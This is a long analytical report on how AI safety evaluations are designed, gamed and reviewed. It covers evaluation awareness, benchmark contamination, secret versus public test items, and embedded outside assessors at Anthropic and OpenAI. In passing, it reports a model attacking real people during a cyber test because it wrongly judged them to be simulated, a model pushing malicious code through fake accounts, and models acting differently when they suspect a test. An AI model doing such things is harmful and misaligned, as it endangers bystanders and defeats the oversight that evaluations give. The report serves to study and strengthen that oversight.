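The 96% figure does not show that the model changed its behaviour, because a model can suspect it is being tested and still act as it otherwise would. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses more direct evidence from Anthropic, which used tools that read a model's internal activity and asked a judge whether awareness of the test had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.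 But cheema objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared safety tests with similar situations in real use, looking at how agents respond when they meet a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models they studied behaved worse in the tests, although one would expect a model to behave better when it thinks somebody is watching.

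Hsu and Arnesen think the models often misunderstood what the test was for. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. In a follow-up experiment, telling an agent only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or an incorrect one moved its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. An evaluator who adjusted every safety score on the assumption that the model behaved better because it was being tested would therefore make some scores less accurate.

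Evaluators also cannot dismiss bad behaviour just because the model thought that nothing was real. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

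This advice is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's results. A model that attacks people whenever it wrongly classifies them as imaginary is dangerous, so a test that reveals this behavior is important. But the test can't measure how often the model would attack people in ordinary use, because users will put it in simulation-like situations more or less often than the evaluator did.

Models' awareness of being tested also makes progress hard to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagreed about why newer ones behaved better. The newer models' training may have improved, or they may have become better at spotting a test, and a falling rate of misbehaviour fits both explanations. To separate the two explanations, evaluators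 would have to vary how much a situation looks like a test while keeping the opportunity to misbehave the same.

OpenAI has tried to remove the clues. Its method, Deployment Simulation, replays the openings of past conversations with real users and has a new model write the next reply. The company registered predictions in advance for how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would show 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour after release. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately challenging prompts. The realistic openings also seem to make models much less likely to infer that they are being tested.

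The method works only for behaviour common enough to appear in the conversations it replays, so it would be little help with biological weapons. It is also harder to apply to agents, because the evaluator has to imitate the files and outside services that an agent uses. OpenAI points out that outside evaluators generally can't obtain this kind of evidence, since users' conversations are private. The invented company could replay its own users' conversations to check whether its model behaves differently on the 400 requests, but an outsider would usually have to trust the company's report of the result.

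## Which parts of a benchmark should be secret, and which public?

Outsiders found the wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam because they could read its questions, but developers could read them too. Publishing a test therefore makes it easier both to check and to game. However, publishing some parts of a benchmark helps people check it much more than it helps them game it.

### How much contamination inflates a score

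The effect of contamination is hard to measure in commercial models, because outsiders rarely know what text the models were trained on. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained their own models instead. The training data was ordinary web text plus up to 3,162 copies of the test problems and solutions from MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. They trained a separate model for each amount of contamination at each of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million weights.

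With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as models that had not been trained on the test. At around 100 copies, scores jumped almost to the maximum, but the models had memorised the solutions without learning how to do mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, scores fell back to roughly zero. A model with some real mathematical ability would presumably lose only part of its score after such changes, and the size of the drop would suggest how much it had memorised.

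The figure of 100 copies doesn't transfer to leading models. In the study's largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text, but they would be a tiny fraction of the text used to train a leading model. Schaeffer and colleagues found that extra fresh text weakened the effect of contamination. But they also found that larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and leading models are far larger than any in the study.

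Randomness in the model's word choices also weakened the effect. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most likely next word, so it can recite a long solution without a mistake. Raising the temperature to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about two for models with little contamination.

How much contamination matters depends on what people use the score for. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, distinguishes using a benchmark to rank models from using it to certify that a model is good enough. When researchers built a new test set for ImageNet in 2019, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order. A score can therefore rank models well even if it is a poor basis for a pass mark, though the drop doesn't measure contamination because the new images were harder. Contamination can also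 distort rankings if some developers train for the test more than others, but the case for secrecy is strongest when a score decides whether a company may release a model.

### Secret results

Secret questions are little help if developers can also keep their bad results secret. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors write their own prompts and vote for the better of two anonymous replies, so there is no fixed answer key to leak. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on about two million of these contests and found that some developers had tested many unreleased models in private and could choose which to publish. Meta, the developer with 27 private variants mentioned in the first section, tested them shortly before it released Llama 4. The model it made public came second on the leaderboard, according to the paper's conference abstract.

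Choosing the best of many results inflates a score even if all the models are the same. If a developer submits 27 identical copies of a model, and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of a model from Cohere, the AI company where several of them work. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly objected that the margins of error overlap, so the scores are no evidence of a difference in quality. For the same reason, publishing only the higher score would be misleading.

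The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one part of their paper, but about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. None of these figures measures what Meta gained, which would depend on how much its 27 variants differed.

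New votes correct for luck, but they don't stop a developer from using repeated tests to learn what voters like. The leaderboard's organisers said that the version of Llama 4 Meta had submitted was customised for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every result and limit each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. Arena adopted milder rules. In May 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the score would be marked as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. It also promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from that July. The April 2026 version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, applies a similar label to any model that developers tested before release,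 but without a fixed number of votes, and mentions releasing only "a fraction" of the data. Developers can still test several variants and receive the results privately, so readers can't tell how many attempts a high score took.

### Private content, public design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues divide a benchmark into content and design. The content consists of the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether a response matches the key, and the formula that combines the marks. The design consists of what the benchmark is meant to measure (the construct) and the evidence that the scores measure it. They argue for keeping the content private and publishing the design.

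The argument for private content draws on strategic classification, the study of how people respond to a scoring rule when a good score brings rewards. The evaluator first chooses a test, and the developer then decides where to put its effort. Suppose a public benchmark has 400 items. With the same effort, a developer can either drill its model on 40 items that it gets wrong, or make the model 2 percentage points better at all questions of that kind. Drilling adds 40/400, or 10 points, so a developer that cares only about its score will drill. If the evaluator instead draws 400 items secretly from a pool of 20,000, drilling on 40 questions from the pool adds 40/20,000, or 0.2 points on average, which is a tenth of what the general improvement adds.

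Theorists have reached similar conclusions in more general models. In one that Truong and colleagues cite, the best balance between accuracy and the effort people waste on gaming the score requires some randomness in the score. A hidden test with changing items provides this randomness, because the developer can't predict the exact score. In another model, an employer rewards two kinds of work but conceals how much each will count, so the worker has to attend to both. This can work better than any transparent scheme if the worker dislikes risk and knows more than the employer about which kind of work is easier for the worker.

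Secrecy can also backfire. Truong and colleagues acknowledge a result in which hiding the rule makes scores less accurate, particularly when the evaluator doesn't know what the people being scored believe about it. In another, groups pool their results to work out a hidden rule, which gives better-connected groups an advantage. By the same logic, a developer that can submit 27 models to a fixed secret test will learn more about it than a university that submits one. The evaluator therefore needs to limit attempts or replace the items.

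Truong and colleagues compare five existing tests.

| Test | Mostly private | Mostly public | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, the US college admissions test | Current questions | What the test covers, and how well scores predict university grades | Hard to copy for AI, because a developer's computers can record every question |
| NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test | Test images, often even after the test | Procedures, results and analyses of errors, including demographic bias | Outsiders know little about the specific tasks |
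| SEAL, from the data company Scale AI | Questions and scoring thresholds | Broad subjects and a general account of the method | Scale AI also supplies training data to clients |
| Chatbot Arena | Upcoming prompts, and results of unreleased models | Rating formula and some of the data | Developers can tune their models to voters' tastes |
| HELM, from Stanford University | Some medical items, to protect patients | Nearly all questions, responses and scoring code | Models can train on the questions |

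The SAT and the NIST test come closest to the recommended combination, but each has an advantage that most AI benchmarks lack. The SAT's owner can compare scores with students' later grades, and that comparison is much better evidence of validity than a description of the test's design. Companies submit their face recognition algorithms to NIST for testing, whereas leading AI developers rarely let their models' weights leave their own computers.

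Scale AI's SEAL illustrates the risk of relying on a private evaluator. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) uses "private evaluator" for any organisation that hides some or all of its evaluation process. Truong and colleagues cite Bansal and Maini's concern that Scale AI's training data could resemble its tests. A client's model might then do unusually well even if nobody leaked a question.

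The division between content and design is least clear for scoring. Truong and colleagues list the rule that decides whether a response is correct as private content, but elsewhere they include scoring criteria in the design that evaluators should publish. The invented company passed any response that opened with a warning, and publishing one sentence would have exposed that rule. It would also have shown developers how to cheat, but the remedy is to fix the rule. Publishing a rule does little harm if the only practical way to satisfy it is to behave well. But a rubric written for a particular question gives away the answer, so it has to stay secret, along with the answer key.

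### The case for publishing every item

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues instead that evaluators should release the items, the test conditions, each response and each mark by default. A published design describes what a benchmark is meant to test, but readers need the items and the models' responses to check whether it does. To show that releasing this data is practical, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

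One of their examples is a set of deduction questions from bAbI, an older benchmark. A typical item gives several facts, including that Emily is a wolf and that wolves are afraid of mice, and the model must deduce what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped items that the same models tended to get right or wrong. Every item with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, nearly all those with the answer "wolf" into another, and most of the "mouse" and "cat" items into a third. The models' scores therefore depended on which animals they tended to name as well as on their ability to deduce. Nobody could have found this from the benchmark's description or its average scores.

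They also examined a sample of 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a harder, expert-reviewed successor to MMLU. Many items were already easy for the 72 models in the analysis, and some did not separate the generally stronger models from the weaker ones. Someone has to read an item to find out why it fails to separate them.

The audits of Humanity's Last Exam and the SWE-bench tests strengthen this case, because they found faults that earlier reviewers had missed. If the questions had been secret, only people chosen by the owners could have checked them, and an owner that benefits from a high score has little reason to choose its harshest critics.

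The researchers' answer to contamination is less convincing. They point out that a developer who knows which items exist can filter them out of its training data, and that detailed results help outsiders investigate suspicious scores. But filtering depends on the developer's diligence, and a simple filter can miss a reworded question. The researchers accept that some benchmarks may need to hold back items, restrict access to verified users or delay publication. So in practice they disagree with Truong and colleagues mainly about the default, and about who should have to justify an exception.

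### Samples, statistics and retired items

An evaluator could publish a random sample of items and keep the rest. If a share *f* of the items is faulty, the chance that a sample of *k* contains no faulty item is about:

(1 − *f*)ᵏ

A random sample of 20 items has a 12% chance of missing every faulty item if 10% of the items are faulty, and an 82% chance if 1% are. Small samples are better at showing what kinds of questions a benchmark contains than at finding rare faults. Twenty random items from the invented company's suite would include about 15 blunt requests and five textbook questions. If a quarter of the suite were about failed laboratory procedures, the chance of seeing none in the sample would be well under 1%. The company must not choose the sample, because it could pick its 20 best items.

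Another option is to publish statistics about every item without its text. The grid of right and wrong responses was enough to reveal the groups in bAbI, and a list of one-word answers would have explained them. But if every model fails an item, a grid can't show whether the item is hard or its answer key is wrong. It also can't reveal that a scorer makes the same mistake with every model. For example, the company's grid would show a pass for each harmful response that opened with a warning.

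Publishing items after they have served their purpose allows a complete check, but it may come too late to affect a decision. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, propose a system called PeerBench that keeps the delay to about a month. Each round would work as follows:

1. Test writers prepare secret questions and scoring rules, and publish a digital fingerprint of them.
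2. They test models that were already available before the questions existed, and publish fingerprints of the responses.
3. A public source of random numbers selects some of the questions for release. Other test writers check them against the fingerprints and rerun them.
4. The test writers publish all the questions and responses, and never use those questions again.
5. Reviewers rate each set of questions, and better sets count for more in the final scores.

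This order answers part of the objection to secret tests, because the scores become final only after outsiders have read the questions. Test writers would also put down a deposit that they could lose for misconduct or poor work. Wohnig and colleagues have built a prototype, but they leave important problems for later, including how to combine different tests fairly and prevent collusion. Good questions are expensive to write, and the proposal discards all of them after one round. Publishing old questions from a test about biological weapons would be dangerous however long the delay.

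New questions also make it harder to compare scores between rounds. If one model scores 70% in March and another scores 74% on different questions in April, the April questions may just have been easier. The evaluator could check by giving the March model the April questions. If it scores 75%, the April model is probably no better.

### How many items to hold back

A more common compromise is to publish part of a benchmark and keep the rest secret, as a hold-out. The safety benchmark AILuminate, for example, keeps some of its prompts secret. If a model does much better on the public part than on the hold-out, contamination is a likely reason.

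The hold-out has to be fairly large to show this. If *p*₁ is the score on *n*₁ public items and *p*₂ is the score on *n*₂ secret ones, then:

standard error of the gap = √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

Suppose a model scores 80% on 300 public items and 70% on 100 secret ones. The 95% margin of error on the 10-point gap is also about 10 points, so the evidence for a real difference is borderline. Splitting the 400 items equally would reduce the margin to about 8.6 points, and splitting 1,600 items equally would reduce it to about 4.3.

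The hold-out must also test the same mixture of abilities as the public part. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) explored what happens if it doesn't by simulating 40 rounds of a market with six AI developers, 51 customer groups, investors, a regulator and the media. Language models made the strategic decisions in some runs, and fixed rules made them in others. Each developer's model had six abilities, such as reasoning, knowledge and safety, and each of the 13 benchmarks weighted these abilities differently. The researchers compared each benchmark's scores with the satisfaction of the customers whose needs it matched most closely.

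When the simulated evaluator switched from entirely public benchmarks to entirely private ones, the gap between scores and satisfaction shrank for ten benchmarks and widened for three. The three were tests of clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and following instructions. In the simulation, a private version gives slightly different weights to the six abilities. A simplified example with only two abilities shows how this can make a score less accurate. Suppose a model has a level of 0.5 in knowledge and 0.7 in reasoning, and the public clinical test gives them weights of 0.65 and 0.35:

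0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.57

If the private version weights the skills equally, the score rises to 0.60, although the model is no more useful to a doctor. The simulated developers had invested heavily in reasoning because many of the benchmarks rewarded it, so giving reasoning more weight inflated their scores. This stable pattern disappeared when the private version kept the same weights as the public one.

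These results depend on the researchers' assumptions, including the six abilities, the benchmarks' weights and the formula for satisfaction. Measuring the gap only against customers who cared most about safety reversed four of the 13 results. The simulation also uses a single change in the weights to represent contamination, training for the test and deliberately different hold-outs, so it can't show how much memorisation a real hold-out would prevent. Dave and colleagues present it as a source of hypotheses, not predictions. An easy precaution against the problem they identify is to write all the items first, then choose the secret ones at random.

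### What evaluators should disclose

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), the country's AI safety institute recommends openness by default. Evaluators should explain what the test is for, how they measured it, which model and settings they used, how uncertain the results are, and any conflicts of interest. The advice on scoring is more specific than Truong and colleagues' division. Evaluators should disclose the scoring formula or code, the instructions to human graders, the prompt and version of any language model used as a scorer, and how far people checked that model's scores.

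The exceptions are dangerous material, attack methods that would help someone misuse a model, and test items that could end up in training data. When a dataset has to stay secret, the institute recommends describing how it was created and validated, perhaps with some artificial examples. Trusted bodies such as governments could see more than the public, and developers may need full details of weaknesses to fix them. The institute leaves open how much of a benchmark to hold back, but warns that holding back only a small part offers little protection, since developers can use the published items to generate similar training data.

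The invented company could follow most of this advice without publishing any dangerous requests. It could release its definition of biological misuse, the scorer's instructions, the results of an expert check on the scorer, and the number of items of each kind, and show the 400 requests only to vetted specialists. But an attacker could see from the two empty categories which approaches the company had never tested, so it should write items for those categories, and fix any problems they reveal, before it publishes the counts.

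## How do outside reviewers judge a company's internal evaluations today?

If the invented company showed its 400 requests to vetted specialists, everyone else would have to rely on what the specialists reported. Several AI companies already have such arrangements with METR, the nonprofit that measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. METR's staff read confidential documents under a nondisclosure agreement, question the company and publish their conclusions. METR once stressed that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight, but its later reviews describe in some detail what outsiders can learn this way and how much the company controls.

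### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Anyone with a model's weights can retrain it to ignore its safety training. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI therefore retrained a copy to test whether it could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks enough to reach "High", a level of dangerous capability defined in OpenAI's safety policy. METR (2025) reviewed the method behind these experiments.

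OpenAI required each recommendation to concern catastrophic risk, to either add to the tests or draw out more of the model's ability, and to be feasible within 14 business days. METR did not assess the decision to release the weights. OpenAI gave METR an early draft of the research paper, details of the training data, and transcripts from a trial with another model, o4-mini. It then met with METR and other reviewers to answer questions.

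METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. It was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's earlier model o3 had not outscored experts, so a new model's result on it might decide whether that model counted as High. METR asked for extra checks. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. A reviewer who sees a test only after release can still find such a fault, but too late to affect the decision.

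OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's table lists eight as implemented, and METR considered one more urgent recommendation only partly addressed. Such counts can also overstate how much was done. METR had asked how scores in both biology and cybersecurity rise when the model gets more computing power per question, and it counted the request as met when OpenAI published this for one evaluation.

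The partly addressed recommendation was to publish clear criteria for classing a model as High. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that includes test results, possible threats and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, its reasoning for them or how it had registered them. METR could therefore check how OpenAI had run the tests, but not which result would have changed the classification. Reed and colleagues had found a similar gap in three companies' safety reports.

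OpenAI also had to approve METR's text. In discussing the missing criteria, METR had originally mentioned differences between the published paper and the earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove this because the company treats drafts as confidential. METR disclosed the removal in a footnote and said that its conclusions had not changed, but readers can't tell how the two versions differed.

### A survey of 16 employees

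By early 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the ceiling of most of its tests of autonomous work. The company still had to judge the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D), and concluded that it was very low. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

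METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, found several flaws in this survey. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at one in a thousand would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting employees write any percentage.

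The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Respondents read that the survey was one of the company's main inputs for ruling a dangerous level of capability in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that employees could judge such things accurately. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%.

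Five of the 16 employees initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it received only summaries of these conversations. But even fair corrections bias a result if they all go in the same direction. If two of the other 11 employees had misread the question and given too low an answer, nobody would have found out.

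One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic still reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR considered this inaccurate because only 15 participants had said they didn't believe it did.

The reasoning around the survey also had gaps. AI could greatly speed up AI research without automating all of it, for example by running every experiment while people choose the direction. Anthropic had also assumed, without arguing for it, that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous fields, such as weapons research.

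METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. A reader who saw only that METR agreed might conclude that the survey was sound and accept the same kind of evidence for the next model, which would have no record of public use.

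Anthropic had shown METR the survey questions, an internal review of the risk report and some results from its monitoring for faster AI research. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements in March and a draft in April, then wrote two versions of its review. The first covers the report as it stood. The second assumes two corrections METR expected, that Anthropic would make the missing answer clear and add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements, so it drops one significant criticism and one minor one. METR recommends that readers use the first version. Both versions include the survey's main flaws, because editing the report could not change the questions employees had already answered.

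### A low risk for the wrong reason

In October 2026, METR published a review of another part of Anthropic's reasoning, about whether its models might act against people's intentions when the stakes are high. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal risk report of August 2026, and they describe it as relatively lightweight.

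The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the main reason to think the risk is low will weaken as models become more capable, and the company's evaluations may not show when that reason no longer holds.

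Jurkovic and colleagues became less confident in Anthropic after seeing confidential examples that it had withheld from the public report. The examples led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders who read only the public report could not have corrected for this.

Anthropic could have vetoed this review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. METR made only minor changes to wording and method in response to Anthropic's comments. METR expects different terms for later work, because Anthropic announced much deeper access for outside evaluators five days before the review appeared.

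### What a redaction statement tells readers

A company can weaken a critical review by removing the evidence for the criticism, even if the conclusion stays the same. To limit this, METR has negotiated the right to state publicly whether a company removed anything and whether any conclusion depended on the removed material.

Suppose a reviewer of the invented company's suite writes that the scorer passes harmful responses if they open with a warning, and the company removes this sentence as a trade secret. If the contract forbids the reviewer to mention the removal, the rest of the review may read like mild approval. If the contract allows it, the reviewer can say that the company removed a finding that greatly lowered their confidence in the 2% result. Readers would then know not to rely on the score, even without knowing what was wrong.

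The most important use of this right so far came in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR responded with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

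| METR's review | Company's power over the text | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|
| METR on gpt-oss, October 2025 | Approval | A comparison with a confidential draft |
| METR on automated R&D, May 2026 | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on misalignment, October 2026 | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| METR on faster AI research, November 2026 | Redaction of any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

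The effect of a redaction depends partly on how clear the removed evidence was. If 19 of 20 experiments support the same conclusion, a one-line summary loses little. But much of the evidence that Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it. Other experts might have weighed it differently if they could have seen it.

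In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Reviewers can also assess what a company removes from its reports. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and read five passages that the public version leaves out. A reviewer who has seen both versions can tell the public whether the shorter one is misleading.

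A redaction statement covers only what the reviewer saw. In a 2025 review of an earlier sabotage report, METR had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were given in good faith, and it warned that its practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review. The statement also can't correct for reviews that are never published. Suppose reviewers write six favourable reports and four critical ones, and companies veto two of the critical ones. Readers then see eight accurate reports, 75% of them favourable, when 60% of the original ten were.

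METR had some protection against this in its May 2026 review. Anthropic let it say publicly throughout the process that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR wants companies to give up general vetoes and keep only the right to redact.

### Evaluators who work inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies also promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

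Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the first arrangement. Six METR employees receive company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can describe these redactions in general terms and say whether it thinks they are justified. Anthropic also works with other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

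Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's November assessment of faster AI research, so the terms of that assessment were evidently broader. The narrow categories would be an improvement if they would have prevented many of those redactions, but they might still have allowed them, because details of how a company does its AI research could easily overlap with details of its model architecture.

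OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces agreements with four organisations, each covering its own subject.

| Assessor | Subject | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
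| Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models | Monitoring and correcting models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts | METR sets the priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | Scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations | Six weeks; a public report about released models |

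Transluce's pilot assessment of OpenAI comes closest to auditing a company's benchmarks. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes plans to examine how well selected internal tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to exploit the scoring. From early December, Transluce's staff can read those tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and OpenAI's written arguments that its models are safe. They can also run some of their own tests on a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally.

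OpenAI chooses which evaluations to show Transluce and decides whether to grant requests for more. A company could hide its worst tests this way, just as the invented company could hand an inspector its best 20 items. Transluce will therefore report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

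The public will not see any results about internal-only models. Suppose a test for deception works well on released models but fails on a new internal one because that model has learned to recognise the test. The public report could describe only the successes, although the failure would matter more in deciding whether to trust the test in future.

Under another unusual rule, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain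 such conditions publicly an essential part of the agreement.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangements fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work for OpenAI, because Goodfire mainly helps the company's researchers improve their models. Such work may make the models safer, but it is not an outside check on the company.

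### How much assurance an audit can give

The word "audit" could describe either a six-week visit or a permanent office, which provide different grounds for a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish them. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of one system, much like the better existing outside testing. The higher levels require deeper access and depend less on the company's own statements. At level 4, auditors check continuously, using methods meant to withstand deliberate deception. Countries could rely on such audits to enforce a treaty.

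For the invented company's suite, the levels might support statements like these:

| Level | What an auditor might be able to say |
|---|---|
| 1 | The documents we received show that three-quarters of the items are blunt requests. |
| 2 | Internal records and interviews also show that the company tried no other version of the suite. |
| 3 | We obtained the main records ourselves, and found no sign that the company had altered them. |
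| 4 | This is still true today, and the company could not easily deceive us about it. |

These statements concern whether the evidence is complete and genuine. They don't make the suite a better test, so even at level 4 the auditor would also have to evaluate the suite against a standard. That requires knowledge of biology and measurement as well as access.

Brundage and colleagues also propose that other auditors repeat some audits, and that someone oversee the auditors. Repeating an audit would show how much its result depends on who did it. If two teams disagreed about a secret suite as much as the AI agents and engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro did, a regulator would want to know before relying on either. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the work of firms that audit listed companies. An equivalent body for AI could read the confidential evidence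 behind a sample of reviews and check whether it supports the conclusions.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Cotra makes a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Companies seldom state their safety claims precisely enough for anyone to verify or refute them, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Unlike financial auditors, who can apply agreed rules to a company's accounts, AI auditors often have to decide what would count as evidence, so Cotra wants the evidence to be public as far as possible.

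Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial answer by proposing that evaluators build each assessment around specific claims they try to verify or refute. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo includes four such claims, one of which is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single well-documented attempt would refute this claim, but showing that no attempt occurred is much harder because the records might be incomplete or the monitors might have missed one.

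Readers also need to know how an audit was done. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every audit report cover who the auditors are, what they examined, their methods, the access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and how others can review or challenge the result. Most of the reports reviewed in the paper left out important context, including auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and type of access.

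METR's May 2026 review would do well on access and process, since it lists the confidential documents and dates each stage, but it is weaker on identity because it refers only to "a small team within METR". Transluce plans to report its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If several assessors did the same, readers could compare the terms that different companies offer.

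### What European rules require

The EU's AI Act gives some of these practices a legal basis. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The accompanying code of practice covers evaluation quality in more detail. It is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act.

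Signatories to the code commit to evaluations with high scientific and technical rigour, which covers internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result has internal validity if it is not an artefact of how the evaluator ran the test, and external validity if it also holds outside the test. The code also requires qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe enough or the company has searched for a suitable evaluator and found none.

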